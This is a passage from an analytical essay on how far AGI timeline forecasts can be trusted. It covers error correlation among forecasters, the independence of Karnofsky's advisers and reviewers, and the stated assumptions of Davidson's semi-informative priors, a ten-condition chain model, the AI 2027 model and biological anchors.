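The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large the group. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling for experts who give probabilities. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes such upper bounds as "remarkably low". The bounds are low because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If each forecaster's date for AGI is typically off by 20 years, the average of five independent forecasts will typically be off by about 9. With *r* = 0.6, the average of five will be off by about 16.5 years and the average of a thousand by about 15.5.

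Correlations this high occur among professional economists. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses a long-running quarterly survey of American forecasters and estimates the correlation of their errors at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, the survey's 38 or so participants count as about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth and 1.5 to 1.7 of inflation. Adding forecasters beyond the fifth brought little improvement.

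Nobody can calculate *r* for forecasts of AGI, because that would take many forecasts with known outcomes. Even with such data, correcting for dependence is hard. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) tried several ways of combining forecasts from four economic models whose errors correlated at 0.82 to 0.96. One method, which used the estimated correlations to set the weights, did badly. In one case the models predicted growth of between 3.3 and 8.5 percent and actual growth was 6.8 percent, but this method forecast −9.0 percent. A simple average that ignored the correlations did about as well as the better individual models. Dependent forecasts are therefore still worth averaging, as long as nobody overstates the average's certainty.

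A low effective number doesn't show that a group is wrong, either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 counted as about 3.5 independent judges, but the researchers warned that this number does not predict how often the majority will be right. Three stronger models from different companies counted as only 1.4, and their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed group of eleven strong and weak judges counted as 3.8 but was slightly less accurate, at 91.5 percent.

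### The advisers behind the 2016 estimate

In his 2016 estimate, Karnofsky gave the most weight to the views of three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". GiveWell is a charity evaluator that he co-founded, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He acknowledged that all three were early in their careers, that they were not a representative sample of AI researchers and that relying too heavily on them was risky.

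He used them anyway, mainly because they were willing to talk at length. He could question them, and listen to them question each other, about what AI still couldn't do and how hard each problem looked. He also thought all three were at the cutting edge of the field. He would have preferred a group of leading researchers from many areas, perhaps using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. But he doubted they would give the time, and thought arranging it might take years. He didn't think it sensible to discard what he had learned just because it came from friends.

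Karnofsky did seek views from more people. Open Philanthropy invited three other early-career researchers to meet with the advisers, and the six then worked together on a list of the main unsolved problems in AI. Their combined views pointed to a probability of ten percent or more. Karnofsky also discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other researchers, in confidence and often briefly, and saw few signs that the conclusions were clearly unreasonable.

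The six researchers would count as 2.4 independent forecasters if their errors correlated at 0.3, 1.5 if they correlated at 0.6, and 1.1 at 0.9. Months of shared discussion and a jointly written document make the higher correlations more plausible. The conversations with other researchers help less than independent estimates would have, since someone who privately put the probability at four percent might not have called ten percent unreasonable.

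Consulting the same people today would raise a further problem, because Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic and now have a commercial interest in the answer as well as a friendship with the person who asked.

### The charge of insularity and the outside reviews

In 2021 Karnofsky answered a sceptic who wanted to wait for a field of hundreds or thousands of experts who criticise one another and reach a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was insular but gave three reasons not to wait. First, transformative AI might arrive before such a field existed, and, as with the COVID-19 pandemic, every extra year of preparation would be valuable. Second, publicising the argument was the best way to attract someone who could refute it. Third, people who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem, so he accepted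 some risk of self-delusion in order to act when it mattered most.

The points about time and about acting early concern what to do under uncertainty, so a reader can accept both and still count Open Philanthropy's reports as little more than one opinion. Publishing the reports does bear on independence, because strangers who look for mistakes are less likely to share their writers' blind spots. But a lack of refutations is weak evidence that the reports are right, because the best critics may not be trying. Karnofsky raised the possibility that they found the idea too silly to engage with.

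Open Philanthropy had also commissioned outside reviews. Machine learning researchers reviewed biological anchors, academics who work on uncertainty and probability reviewed semi-informative priors, and economists reviewed a report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. For an earlier report on how much computation the brain does, the organisation published notes from more than 20 conversations with experts. Some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, though Karnofsky said none of the disagreements seemed to show that a report contradicted a clear consensus. Two reports, one extrapolating economic history and the other examining past AI forecasts, had no outside review.

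*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists the reviewers and their positions and judges them "seemingly credible". The team did not analyse what the reviewers had written, so its finding covers only their credentials.

The list also gives some idea of how independent the reviewers were. Biological anchors had seven, one of them anonymous. Four of the six named reviewers had ties to organisations or funders concerned with advanced AI: the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford; DeepMind's AGI safety team; Anthropic; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for one reviewer's AI safety research. The other two were a professor in Toronto and a doctoral student in Washington.

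The twelve names under semi-informative priors are more varied. Several are growth economists, so the list probably includes people who reviewed the report on explosive growth. It also includes Robin Hanson, an economist who has put human-level AI more than a century away, and Aschenbrenner, who later forecast AGI by 2027. The model with the higher probability for 2036 therefore had the reviewers closest to the community that expects AI soon, partly because it is a model of AI and many of the people qualified to check it work on AI.

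A review can catch mistakes in an argument, but it doesn't supply a second estimate. The red team was also close to the community. It wrote for a competition run by Training for Good, a group within effective altruism, and published the result on a forum for the movement. One of its suggestions was to check whether Open Philanthropy had missed Chinese-language research on AI timelines, which would have widened the search.

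### How forecasters come to share errors

Forecasts can lack independence even before forecasters exchange views, because the question attracts some people more than others. Karnofsky needed advisers who would do demanding, speculative work that was unlikely to help their careers. Someone who thinks transformative AI is a century away has little reason to volunteer for such work.

Sceptics are also less likely to publish a number. In 2024 a researcher who was new to AI safety gathered published timeline predictions, starting with well-known names, and found that the sample leaned heavily towards short timelines. The researcher suspected that newcomers first hear about the people who are most worried, and so looked for sceptics. Hanson had given rough figures, but the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell had argued against short timelines without giving a date. A reader then objected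 that Hanson looked out of place beside leading AI researchers. Adding sceptics made the range of opinion more complete, but it can't produce a reliable average, because the result depends on how many the compiler adds.

A survey's independence also depends on whom it invites. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, a much broader criterion than personal acquaintance. In aggregate, they gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 10 percent figure therefore doesn't depend on Karnofsky's circle. But all respondents read the same question, and its wording can bias their answers in the same direction. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance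 was more than 60 years later.

Independent forecasters can lose their independence by talking to each other. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), people who can see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and the group can become less accurate. The teamwork and reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament gave participants a reason to agree whether or not they had learned anything.

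Funding could bias forecasts, but the documented ties are to forecasters with both higher and lower estimates. Open Philanthropy employed both Cotra and Davidson, whose estimates for 2036 fall on opposite sides of ten percent. According to Karnofsky, it had also funded Tetlock by May 2016. Tetlock later became a leading researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the superforecasters' low probabilities, but Karnofsky's remark doesn't establish who paid for the institute's panels. A rule against forecasts with ties to Open Philanthropy would exclude Davidson's report, the best-known source of a low probability, along with Cotra's. Funding probably affects who can spend a year on the question more than it affects the number they reach.

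People also pass on arguments without the evidence for them. Karnofsky wrote that before Open Philanthropy produced its reports, he and his colleagues had taken their ideas mostly, or perhaps entirely, from other people. On key factual points, they often relied on their impressions of what others who had thought hard about the topic believed. If those people were doing the same, several opinions could trace back to one guess. Karnofsky also said that his best guesses were similar to those of Cotra's biological anchors model. Cotra's model, her personal forecast and Karnofsky's forecast therefore amount to not much more than one independent source.

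Models can overlap in the same way. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model from 2023, estimates how much computation a language model would need to write scientific papers that a reader could not tell from a human's. Cotra's model instead uses a comparison with the brain. But both project spending, hardware prices and improvements in algorithms in much the same way. If extra computation stops producing more capable AI, both models will be wrong.

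*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a newer problem: many forecasters now privately consult the same AI systems. People who have never met can then make the same mistake, and a list of their friends and funders would not reveal this shared influence.

### Shared habits among people who expect later dates

The same applies to forecasters who expect AI later. Superforecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. That works well for elections and wars, but it may bias them all in the same direction on a technology with no close precedent. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave too low a probability to all four AI outcomes that later occurred, which is consistent with a shared error. Thirty superforecasters with an error correlation of 0.6 would count as 1.6 independent forecasters. Superforecasters don't all agree, however. Samotsvety,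 which includes many of them, has given shorter timelines than the tournament's experts did.

Academic sceptics share sources too. Anyone who dismissed expert forecasts because of Armstrong and Sotala's original comparison was relying on a misread spreadsheet column. Ten articles citing that comparison would all have repeated the same error.

Leaders of AI laboratories know a lot about the technology but have a commercial interest in the forecast. Karnofsky compared relying only on AI researchers to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all suggested that AI might match people within about five years, a prospect that helps their companies raise money or sell chips. LeCun accused such companies of exaggerating out of self-interest, but he was then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of their competitors. Commercial interest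 can also lead companies to predict later dates, since a company that fears regulation may prefer to describe dangerous AI as remote.

### Whether experts who defer to one another add evidence

Philosophers have argued about a more basic version of the problem. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. For a second person's agreement to count, it has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first person already accepts it:

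*P(second agrees | first accepts, claim true) > P(second agrees | first accepts, claim false)*

Suppose an adviser is judging the claim that a thorough investigation would put the probability of transformative AI at ten percent or more. If the adviser would accept the claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false, their acceptance doubles the odds that it is true. A second, equally reliable adviser who reached the same view independently would double the odds again. One who simply followed the first would leave them unchanged. One who mostly deferred to the first, and would agree 95 percent of the time if the claim were true and 80 percent if it were false, would multiply them by about 1.2.

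Jennifer Lackey objected in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that relying on someone else does not by itself make an opinion worthless. An expert may accept a colleague's view after considering how reliable the colleague is and watching for evidence against the view, and would have dissented if something had looked wrong. A follower who can't tell a true claim from a false one is hardly an expert at all. Lackey is right about how experts normally behave, but Goldman can accept her point, since the careful expert she describes is more likely to agree when a claim is true than when it is false, and so passes his test. In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett proposed that how much an extra opinion is worth depends on how predictable the agreement was. If an observer could have been certain beforehand that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared conclusion is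 worth only as much as one person's.

Karnofsky's advisers were free to give a less favourable answer, and he would have lowered his estimate if they had. But they were three friends with an interest in advanced AI, and few observers in 2016 would have been surprised that they agreed it had at least a ten percent chance of arriving within twenty years. Their agreement was stronger evidence than one opinion, but much weaker than three independent opinions.

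Predictable agreement isn't always a bad sign, because people may agree after looking at the same good evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines experts whose opinions are correlated because they share evidence. Suppose two experts each average ten accurate measurements, six of which are the same. Their errors correlate at 0.6, so together they count as 1.25 experts, although neither has made a mistake. The shared measurements deserve full weight but should be counted only once. If both experts had used the same faulty instrument, the calculation could still give 1.25, but the measurements would deserve much less weight.

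The correlation doesn't show whether forecasters share evidence or only an impression, but a reader can sometimes tell from what they cite. If they all cite the growth in computation used to train AI, they share evidence that anyone can check. They may share only an impression if they all cite what thoughtful people in their circle believe.

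## Explicit and checkable assumptions

Someone who distrusts a forecaster can still check the forecast if its inputs are stated. To meet this criterion, a method must state every input, let outsiders change it, and include at least some inputs that people can compare with events. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a model can consist entirely of precise guesses about the 2040s, which nobody can check yet.

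Methods that give AGI a low probability can meet this criterion. Davidson's semi-informative prior, which gives 8 percent for AGI by 2036, is one of the most explicit models in the field. A different model, from 2023, gives less than 1 percent by 2043, and its published version includes every number used to calculate that figure.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson's model starts from a question asked by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace's answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

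No year of AI research has produced AGI so far. After *n* failed years, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success next year at 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy counts from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of the field. That makes 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

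Davidson thought this was much too high. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, anyone who applied the rule at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50 percent chance within one year and 91 percent within ten. Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's starting chance of one half with a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance that a sensible person in 1956 would have given to success in the first year. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is

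*1 / (X + n)*

This version of the formula uses Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate. With it, 100 failures reduce a starting chance of 1/100 to 1/200. With a slower setting that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, they reduce it only to 1/110.

The chance of failing again next year is (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*). To find the chance of failing for sixteen years in a row, multiply sixteen such fractions. Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, so with *X* = 300 and *n* = 64 the product is

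*363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379*

This gives a 95.8 percent chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2 percent. The same arithmetic works for any other starting value.

| First-trial probability | Its place in Davidson's report | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 20% |
| 1/50 | Higher values are hard to justify | 12% |
| 1/100 | Top of his favoured range | 9% |
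| 1/300 | Central value | 4% |
| 1/1000 | Bottom of his favoured range | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | Lower values are hard to justify | 0.5% |

To get a ten percent probability of AGI by 2036 from this version, a reader needs a first-trial probability of at least 1/81. A first-trial probability of 1/*X* implies roughly even odds of AGI within the first *X* years, so the case for a ten percent floor depends on whether a sensible observer at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected AGI to take about 80 years or about 300. Davidson concluded that 64 years of failure do little by themselves to justify a low figure. Anyone whose estimate is below about 5 percent must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

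He settled on 1/300 by looking at other ambitious projects. They included about ten technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, earlier inventions that had transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He counted how many had succeeded after a given number of years, used those counts to estimate a starting chance, and checked whether the resulting forecasts looked reasonable. The choice of comparison cases is a matter of judgment, and Epoch AI considers it the most important part of the model.

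Explicit inputs let readers catch errors. Epoch AI's explanation gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 percent, but his report uses 1/300. A reader with the formula can tell that something is wrong, because a first-trial probability of 4 percent would give 15 percent by 2036. The formula gives 4 percent when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

### From 4 percent to 8

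Besides counting each year as an attempt at AGI, Davidson tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. He expected both to grow fast, so these methods count many more attempts before 2036 and raise the probability of AGI by then.

| What counts as an attempt | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
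|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His central estimate gives each of these three versions 30 percent of the initial weight and leaves 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15, or 8.1 percent. The full calculation also puts some weight on counting from 2000 and reduces the weight on versions that implied AGI was likely by 2020, but the result is still about 8 percent.

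The range of 1 to 18 percent comes from changing these choices together. For the low end, Davidson used a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignored computation and gave a 20 percent chance to AGI being impossible. For the high end, he used 1/100, counted mostly from 2000 and put 80 percent of the weight on researchers and computation. He said he set the weights by intuition.

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will have 70 failures and ten years left. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 will then be 369/379, so the chance of AGI will be 2.6 percent, down from 4.2 percent. Nearly all of that drop comes from the shorter wait, because the chance for a single year falls only from 1/364 to 1/370. Updating the other two versions, and therefore the 8 percent, would require new figures for researchers and computation.

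The calendar-year version counts those six years as six more failures and ignores the progress made in them, including the jump in language models' mathematics scores and the gold-medal result at the Olympiad. Epoch AI listed this omission among the model's weaknesses in 2022, when AI systems were so far from AGI that it made the near-term figures too high. By 2026 it may well make them too low.

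One academic who reviewed Davidson's report before publication thought its central estimate was about as reasonable as any other single number, but would not have bet money on it. The reviewer suspected that ten clever people could each think of factors Davidson had missed, and that if AGI needed three breakthroughs, the model would need new settings after each one. Davidson had tried models with several steps and found similar results for 2036, partly because he built those models without assuming how many steps researchers had already completed.

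The reviewer's larger objection was to reporting one probability at all. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it will both say 50 percent, though the first knows much more. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted probability distributions and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Davidson conceded that averaging suits only people who want to maximise expected value, and worked out how the advice could differ. Suppose preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not preparing is always worth 1. If one of five equally weighted distributions treats AGI as near, preparing has an expected value of only 0.6, so someone maximising expected value wouldn't prepare. But the worst-case regret is 1 for preparing and 2 for not preparing, so someone minimising that regret should prepare. They would therefore want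 to see the five distributions as well as their average.

### A chain of ten conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions that must all hold by 2043 and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest and used the contest's demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

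| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
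| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The five technical conditions multiply to about 1.1 percent and the five about derailment to about 38 percent. Together they give 0.4 percent.

None of the ten probabilities is extreme. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a co-author told critics that the product was so small because both authors were uncertain about each step. The geometric mean is 58 percent. If it were 79 percent, the product would be ten percent. Changing only one probability has much less effect. A reader who felt certain that AGI would cost under $25 an hour would get 2.5 percent. One who was certain of the first three conditions would get 10.4 percent, by 2043 rather than 2036.

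Part of the gap between this forecast and Karnofsky's comes from their different definitions. Under Karnofsky's, an AI that did the work of human scientists and set off a new industrial revolution would count as transformative even if nobody had built a good robot.

Events have tested very little of the chain so far. None of the five derailments had stopped AI development by October 2026. If their risk is spread evenly over the twenty years, three years without a derailment raise the probability of avoiding all five from 38 to about 44 percent, and the chain's total probability from 0.40 to about 0.46 percent.

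The evidence behind the numbers is easier to check. The same reply cited self-driving cars as a reason to doubt fast learning, since they had learned more slowly than human teenagers despite enormous investment. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so slow learning did not prevent success. But Waymo needed years of driving on real roads to get there, and the reply had described such slow, expensive feedback from the real world as the obstacle.

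A commenter in the discussion checked the brain comparison behind the 16 percent against what AI could already do. On the commenter's reading, the paper assumed that each firing of a synapse, a connection between brain cells, was worth 1 million to 10 million computer operations. Matching human vision would then take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI had already matched people on a range of visual tasks. The reply was that AI did not have to imitate brain cells precisely, and that it was indeed already far better than the brain at some things. This avoids the absurd conclusion but makes it less clear how much the brain should count in setting the 16 percent.

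The commenter was also unsure what the 60 percent for algorithms referred to. The answer was that it was the probability of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computation. Even when a forecast gives an explicit number, nobody can check it if the claim is too vague to show what would make it wrong.

### Whether long chains understate the probability

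The commenter's most general objection was that the chain makes AGI look harder than it is, because it requires every condition to be met separately. Very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI that automated research could help design the robots. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by assuming that all five must be. If each has a 50 percent chance, that method gives 3 percent, but the right answer is 50 percent because a high value in one can offset a low value in another.

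The reply was that the pair had multiplied conditional probabilities, which account for how success at one step makes the next more likely. If three steps each have a 50 percent chance on their own and are unrelated, all three will succeed 12.5 percent of the time. If success at the first raises the chance of the second to 80 percent, and success at both raises the chance of the third to 90 percent, all three will succeed 36 percent of the time. According to the reply, the pair's unconditional probabilities for some steps were far lower than those in the table.

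*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* also limits how much help from AI it assumes. It argues that an early AGI cannot speed up construction of the chip factories and power plants needed to train it, and that only its predecessors could, such as better narrow AI or a human-level system too expensive for general use.

This is a good answer to the charge that they ignored connections between the steps, but it does not help if some of the steps are unnecessary. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of working around each of the five technical conditions if it fails. Their probabilities rise to 72, 58, 41, 72 and 62 percent, and the final figure rises about sevenfold, from 0.4 to 2.9 percent. That is still far below ten percent, so anyone who wants to get ten percent from this chain has to dispute the numbers as well as the structure.

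The model also uses a single figure of 40 percent, although the right number depends on when AGI arrives, a date the model never estimates. The reply conceded that slow learning would be no obstacle if AGI existed in 2023, but a serious one if it arrived in 2038, with only a few years left for training.

### A short-timeline model under the same test

The model behind *AI 2027* is as open to inspection as the two low-probability models, because the AI Futures Project published its code and described its parameters. In 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist reviewed the code and tried different inputs.

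The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizon. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. In one variant the doubling time stays the same. In another, to which the group gave about 45 percent of the weight, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then even infinitely many doublings take only

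*T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T*

With *T* = 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. For the horizon a superhuman coder would need, one of the group's two main forecasters chose a month and a half of work and the other chose ten years. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each level, before the model adds any further acceleration from AI-assisted research.

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
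|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by about eight months if it shrinks. Much of the threshold's apparent effect therefore comes from the choice of curve.

The initial time horizon also has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. The critique cited a Reddit user who changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The group replied that nobody should change that input alone. If doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable, a system with a tiny horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. This defence is coherent, but it means an outsider can't safely change one input without knowing which others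 should change with it.

The physicist also questioned the choice of curve. He found that two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, closely fit METR's eleven data points, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves that a reasonable person might defend, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

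The group agreed that many curves fit the data. It argued for a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, based on what the horizon measures. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, and the skills long tasks need, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one long task to another. After the exchange, the group thought it should have given the accelerating curve more than 45 percent. The critic still thought the curve had little support, so making the assumption explicit had not brought the two sides closer.

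The exchange was more productive in finding a mistake in the code. The physicist ran the model backwards and found that it made AI research about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at only 3 to 30 percent. The group traced this to how the model filled in the years between now and the superhuman coder. It took the geometric mean of the speeds, 1.1 and 8.5, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. It should have taken the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and added one, which gives 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date about nine months later.

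The write-up of the group's preferred method fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A table listed those dates, so the assumption was technically explicit, though a reader could still think the dates came from the data.

Corrections from this critic and another, plus a few of the group's own, moved one forecaster's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. The group paid each critic $500. In its next model, it replaced the fixed 10 percent shortening with a range centred on 8 percent. With the old starting values, that change alone would move the point of infinite growth from 45 to 56 months away.

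A shift of more than two years is a large correction to a forecast that attracted attention for its early date. The corrected forecast still makes a superhuman coder likely well before 2036, so the correction weakens the case for 2027 much more than the case for ten percent by 2036. The physicist drew a harsher lesson, that people shouldn't base life decisions on weak models that look rigorous. The group replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. The correction supports the group on this point, because people could find the nine-month coding error only by checking an explicit model, which judgment alone doesn't provide.

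### Other people's inputs in biological anchors

Cotra's biological anchors model has separate inputs for the computation that transformative AI needs, the price of computation, spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. Others can therefore keep her model and replace her forecasts of these inputs. Hadshar did this in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, using answers that 31 or 32 superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament.

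| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

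The tournament's questions did not perfectly match Cotra's. For example, the tournament asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters' forecast of faster progress in algorithms also covered only one narrow task, recognising images. Even so, the results differ enough to matter, because the model's output is the probability that someone can afford the computation needed for transformative AI.

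| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% |

Whether a method counts as "low-probability" can depend on who chooses its inputs. Biological anchors is the main model in Karnofsky's table with a figure above ten percent, but with the superforecasters' median inputs it gives about 8 percent by 2036, assuming the chance per year is constant between 2030 and 2050.

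Hadshar compared some of these inputs with estimates that Epoch AI had made by 2023. Computation was already cheaper than either Cotra or the superforecasters had predicted it would be a year or two later, though Cotra was closer. The most expensive training run had already cost more than the $35 million that superforecasters expected by the end of 2024, but far less than the $1 billion that Cotra predicted for 2025. Some tournament participants had used outdated prices, so they predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did.

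The largest cause of the difference in results is how fast spending grows. If the cost of the most expensive training run starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it would reach only about $300 million in 2050. That is about one percent of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which was about $30 billion. It seems very unlikely that nobody will spend that much before 2050. Faster growth would raise the 20 percent figure, and readers can see this only because the spending forecast is a separate input.

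The tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI requires, which is the input that affects the model most. If the requirement is low enough, timelines could be very short even with the superforecasters' values for the other inputs. No event before AGI is likely to reveal the true figure.

### Inputs and structure

When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a less than 4 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's model gave about 35 percent using the superforecasters' own inputs. Part of this gap comes from the question's definition of transformative AI, which required extremely fast economic growth. Hadshar also thought the superforecasters were unlikely to accept the model's assumptions. They may think that affordable computation is not enough for transformative AI, and changing the price of chips in the model would not resolve that disagreement.

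The other models have the same limitation. A reader can change Davidson's 300 to 80, but the model has no input for benchmark scores. Readers of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can raise all ten probabilities but can't add a route that avoids one of the steps. Explicit assumptions let readers find mistakes, as critics of *AI 2027* did within months, but a model can still describe the wrong thing even if all its inputs are correct.

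Past data can partly test a model's structure, as running the *AI 2027* model backwards did. But the same exercise produced two curves that matched for past years and gave completely different values for 2030. To choose between them, a forecaster has to rely on a view of how AI will develop, which usually isn't one of the model's inputs.

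## Transparent reasoning

An assumption can be explicit but unexplained. Davidson gave his reasons for choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300. If he had published the same formula and number without explanation, his assumptions would have been just as explicit, but nobody could have told whether the number came from history or a hunch.

A forecaster can also give reasons without having a model. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts the chance of AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The main reason is the growth in METR's time horizons. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward, though the blogger calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. A shortage of computing power around 2028 or AI's difficulty in learning continuously could push it back. Someone who knows a lot about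 chip supply can therefore see which way to revise the forecast but can't calculate by how much, because no formula connects the reasons to the numbers.

Forecasters can also explain the choices behind a formal model. The AI Futures Project's model originally used time horizons to estimate one of its inputs, the date when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters acknowledged that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies and the other on revenue. Anyone running the model can therefore see why they wanted an alternative to time horizons.

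### What Muehlhauser asked of an author

In *Reasoning Transparency*, Muehlhauser (2017) set out a standard for reports of this kind, meant to help readers decide how far an analysis should change their minds. Readers need to know how the author did the research, where they took shortcuts, what might have biased them, and what would make them reconsider.

His main advice was to open with a summary linked to the fuller arguments, identify the most important considerations, and state how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. That support might be a close study of the relevant experiments, a quick skim of them, trust in experts whose judgment the author can't assess, or a vague impression. One Open Philanthropy report guessed that a better way of measuring sleep would cost between $2 million and $20 million to develop, but it also said that the figures came from vague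 memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten, so readers could tell how little to rely on them.

Muehlhauser also recommended citing page numbers, publishing data and code, and sharing transcripts or summaries of important conversations where practical. He didn't expect everyone to match GiveWell's review of one malaria charity, which has 125 endnotes, because he thought so much documentation wasn't worth the effort for most analysts.

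Stated reasons can still mislead if the author thought of them after reaching the conclusion. When Muehlhauser estimated the probability that various animals are conscious, he started with intuitive numbers, considered what seemed to have influenced them, and only then filled in a table of factors. He told his readers this because they would otherwise have assumed that the factors had produced the probabilities. A timeline forecaster who already feels that 15 percent is about right can likewise adjust a model until it gives 15 percent.

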